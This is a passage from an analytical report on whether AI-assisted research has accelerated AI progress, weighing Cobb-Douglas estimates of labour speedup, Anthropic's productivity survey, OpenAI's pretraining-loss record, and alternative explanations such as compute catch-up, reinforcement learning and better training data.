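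Greenblatt thinks that serial labour acceleration of 40 would do much more than double the pace, and uses a Cobb-Douglas formula for algorithmic progress:

algorithmic progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

A fourfold labour acceleration then speeds up algorithmic progress by a factor of about 2.15. Since Greenblatt attributes two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms and a third to larger training runs, overall progress is 1.75 times as fast. Doubling the speed of overall progress requires a labour acceleration of about 5.3 times. This figure is very sensitive to the labour exponent, and Greenblatt also considers exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible.

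| Basis of the estimate | Labour acceleration needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|
| Greenblatt's formula, labour exponent 0.7 | 3.7 |
| Greenblatt's formula, labour exponent 0.55 | 5.3 |
| AI Futures Project's model, in Greenblatt's account | about 8 |
| Greenblatt's formula, labour exponent 0.3 | 21 |
| Anthropic's system card | about 40 |

The AI Futures Project is the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*. Even the least favourable exponent gives a requirement about half as large as Anthropic's. Anthropic hasn't published its method, so it is unclear whether the company has evidence of a severe compute bottleneck or means something else by "productivity".

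Part of the gap may come from the question in the poll. If the answers measure how much longer the present work would take without AI, researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI speeds up only coding, then an answer of 40 would mean 79 times as much code. Under Cobb-Douglas, the true gain would be √79, or about 9, which is close to the AI Futures Project's figure. Greenblatt similarly suggests that Anthropic's survey may not correspond to any precise measure, and that Anthropic may expect overall progress to double when the survey reaches 40.

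Kwa applies the same formula to the code data. A labour acceleration of 2.8 gives a research speedup of 1.77, and an acceleration of 3.5 would double the pace of research. The 3.5 is lower than the 5.3 because Kwa leaves out the contribution of larger training runs. With Kwa's central estimate of 2.5, algorithmic progress would be about 1.7 times as fast and overall progress about 1.4 times. With Greenblatt's 1.55, they would be only about 1.3 and 1.2 times as fast. All of these speedups are below 2, so Anthropic's statement that progress had not doubled is not evidence against Kwa's estimate.

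The measured speedups are also too small to distinguish a symmetric formula from a strongly asymmetric one. With equal weights on labour and compute, a 2.5-fold labour speedup multiplies research output by 1.58 under Cobb-Douglas (symmetric) and by 1.43 with ρ = −1 (strongly asymmetric). No company can measure its research output precisely enough to detect that difference.

According to the system card, AI mainly sped up the execution of engineering work and helped less with research judgement. Anthropic has tested judgement by finding moments when one of its researchers had made a poor choice and asking models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared the answers. Mythos Preview's suggestion beat the researcher's actual choice in 64 per cent of 129 cases, up from 51 per cent for Anthropic's best model of November 2025. In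 a separate 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20 per cent of the time. The models would therefore be useful for catching mistakes, but could not yet take over the decisions.

Anthropic has also run into Amdahl's law. Once Claude was writing most of the code, human review became a bottleneck, and staff now have far more ideas and prototypes than the company can pursue. Claude also reviews every change, which should ease the bottleneck but not remove it. Anthropic estimates that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

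### OpenAI's pretraining record

If AI has made researchers much more productive, progress should have sped up. OpenAI's data seem at first to show that it has. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed pretraining loss as a shared measure of progress for the industry. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI tested them all on the same part of its own code, which it had kept out of their training.

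*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's record of pretraining loss. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, the probability its models assigned to the correct next token rose by about 2 per cent a year before the change and 17 per cent a year after it.

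The exact ratio is uncertain. METR has since given a range of 4 to 10, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an AI-written article on a Swedish news site. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then began to fall quickly with GPT-5.3. Ord worried that the curve's shape might be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubted this, but pointed out that OpenAI admits the test data are limited. During this period, OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into tokens, which could affect comparisons between older and newer models.

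Even if the measurement is right, a loss that falls seven times faster does not mean that research output is seven times higher, because loss reflects only the first stage of training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward a model for succeeding at practice tasks. Epoch AI (2026) reports that the best score on its own capability index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, the 22-point gap represents more than a year and a half of progress, almost none of which appears in the loss.

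Kaplan (2026) made the same objection to relying on loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and published a loss curve for Anthropic's models in reply to OpenAI. According to Techkoll, METR thought Anthropic's loss had also fallen faster in 2026, but that the speedup was less clear, partly because Anthropic's loss had never levelled off as OpenAI's had. Techkoll also reports that neither Epoch AI's capability index nor METR's own shows a break at the start of 2026. Three METR researchers suggested that models differ in how well they use long outputs to work through a problem. OpenAI could have made most of its earlier gains in that ability, and its more recent ones in pretraining.

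If so, the company may have changed where it made progress more than how fast it progressed overall. In that case, the capability indexes measure research output better than the loss does, and they show much less acceleration in 2026.

### Labour or compute

OpenAI's record would support a large speedup from extra labour only if AI labour had caused the faster fall in loss. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation that doesn't require AI labour, arguing that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and released two years of ordinary human research at once in a model of around March 2026. The company could also catch up on compute. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, so a company that missed two years of that growth would have to increase its training compute 25-fold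 to catch up.

Stored-up research can make steady progress look like a sudden acceleration. If the work behind the recent fall in loss began in early 2024, it makes sense to average over the whole period since then. The loss fell by roughly 0.16 between January 2024 and November 2026, or a little under 0.06 a year. That is less than three times the earlier rate of 0.022, and catching up on compute could explain much of the difference.

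AI labour is also unlikely to have caused the break itself, given the timing. A model released in February or March 2026 contains research from 2025, when AI systems helped much less. OpenAI said in July 2026 that internal coding agents' share of its research compute had grown 100-fold in six months, which Cunningham and colleagues take as a sign that AI has become far more valuable in research. But a share can't exceed 100 per cent, so it was at most 1 per cent at the start of 2026. Most of the AI labour arrived after OpenAI had done the research for the first models on the steeper line, though it may have contributed to the later ones.

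The reported productivity gains are also too small. Under Greenblatt's formula, labour alone would have to accelerate by a factor of about 35 to make research seven times as fast, and by a factor of 12 to make it even four times as fast. Kwa's estimate for Anthropic is 2.5, and OpenAI's acceleration would have to be far higher.

Growth in compute matters about as much as the gains from AI assistance. Kwa assumes that research compute triples each year, which in Greenblatt's formula raises research output by a factor of 1.6. A labour acceleration of 2.5 raises it by about 1.7. So if a company's research got faster over the past year, roughly half of the change, in ratio terms, could come from having more chips. If compute grew eightfold over two years while labour acceleration reached 3.5, research would go 5.1 times as fast, but labour would contribute a factor of only 2.

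Anthropic's models provide another test, though the evidence is equally disputable. METR found that their capability scores began to rise faster, and one reader, dprkay (2026), replotted METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* to see whether a single large model could explain this. A sudden jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, fitted the data well. One would expect a larger model to cause a jump and faster research to cause a steeper slope. Under Greenblatt's formula, overall progress would be 1.63 times as fast with a labour acceleration of about 3.4, which is somewhat above Kwa's estimate but below the poll's 4. However, the fit rests on very few models, and dprkay expected a long delay before a new model's help with research showed up in later ones.

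Reinforcement learning may explain the steeper slope instead. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024 onwards), points out that OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced those models, and that Anthropic's did too in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, since the agents of 2024 were too weak. Anthropic's acceleration may have come later because it began large-scale reinforcement learning later. If AI labour had also doubled the pace, improvement in the best models overall should have sped up twice, but nostalgebraist sees only one doubling at each company.

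This explanation is at least as good as the one based on AI labour, and it fits the modest estimates of how much AI was helping at the time. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd similarly thinks that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly. Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training methods, with AI contributing, could come as early as 2027.

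Researchers could separate some of these causes if OpenAI published the training compute of its 13 models. They could then estimate how much the loss would have fallen with unchanged methods, and attribute the rest to algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies for this kind of information because public estimates of training compute since 2024 are poor. Researchers would also need to know what data the models were trained on. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. OpenAI measures its loss on code, so adding more or better code to the training data could lower the loss sharply without any new algorithm. AI agents might well have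 helped to prepare that data, but confirming this would require a record of who did the work and how much compute they used.
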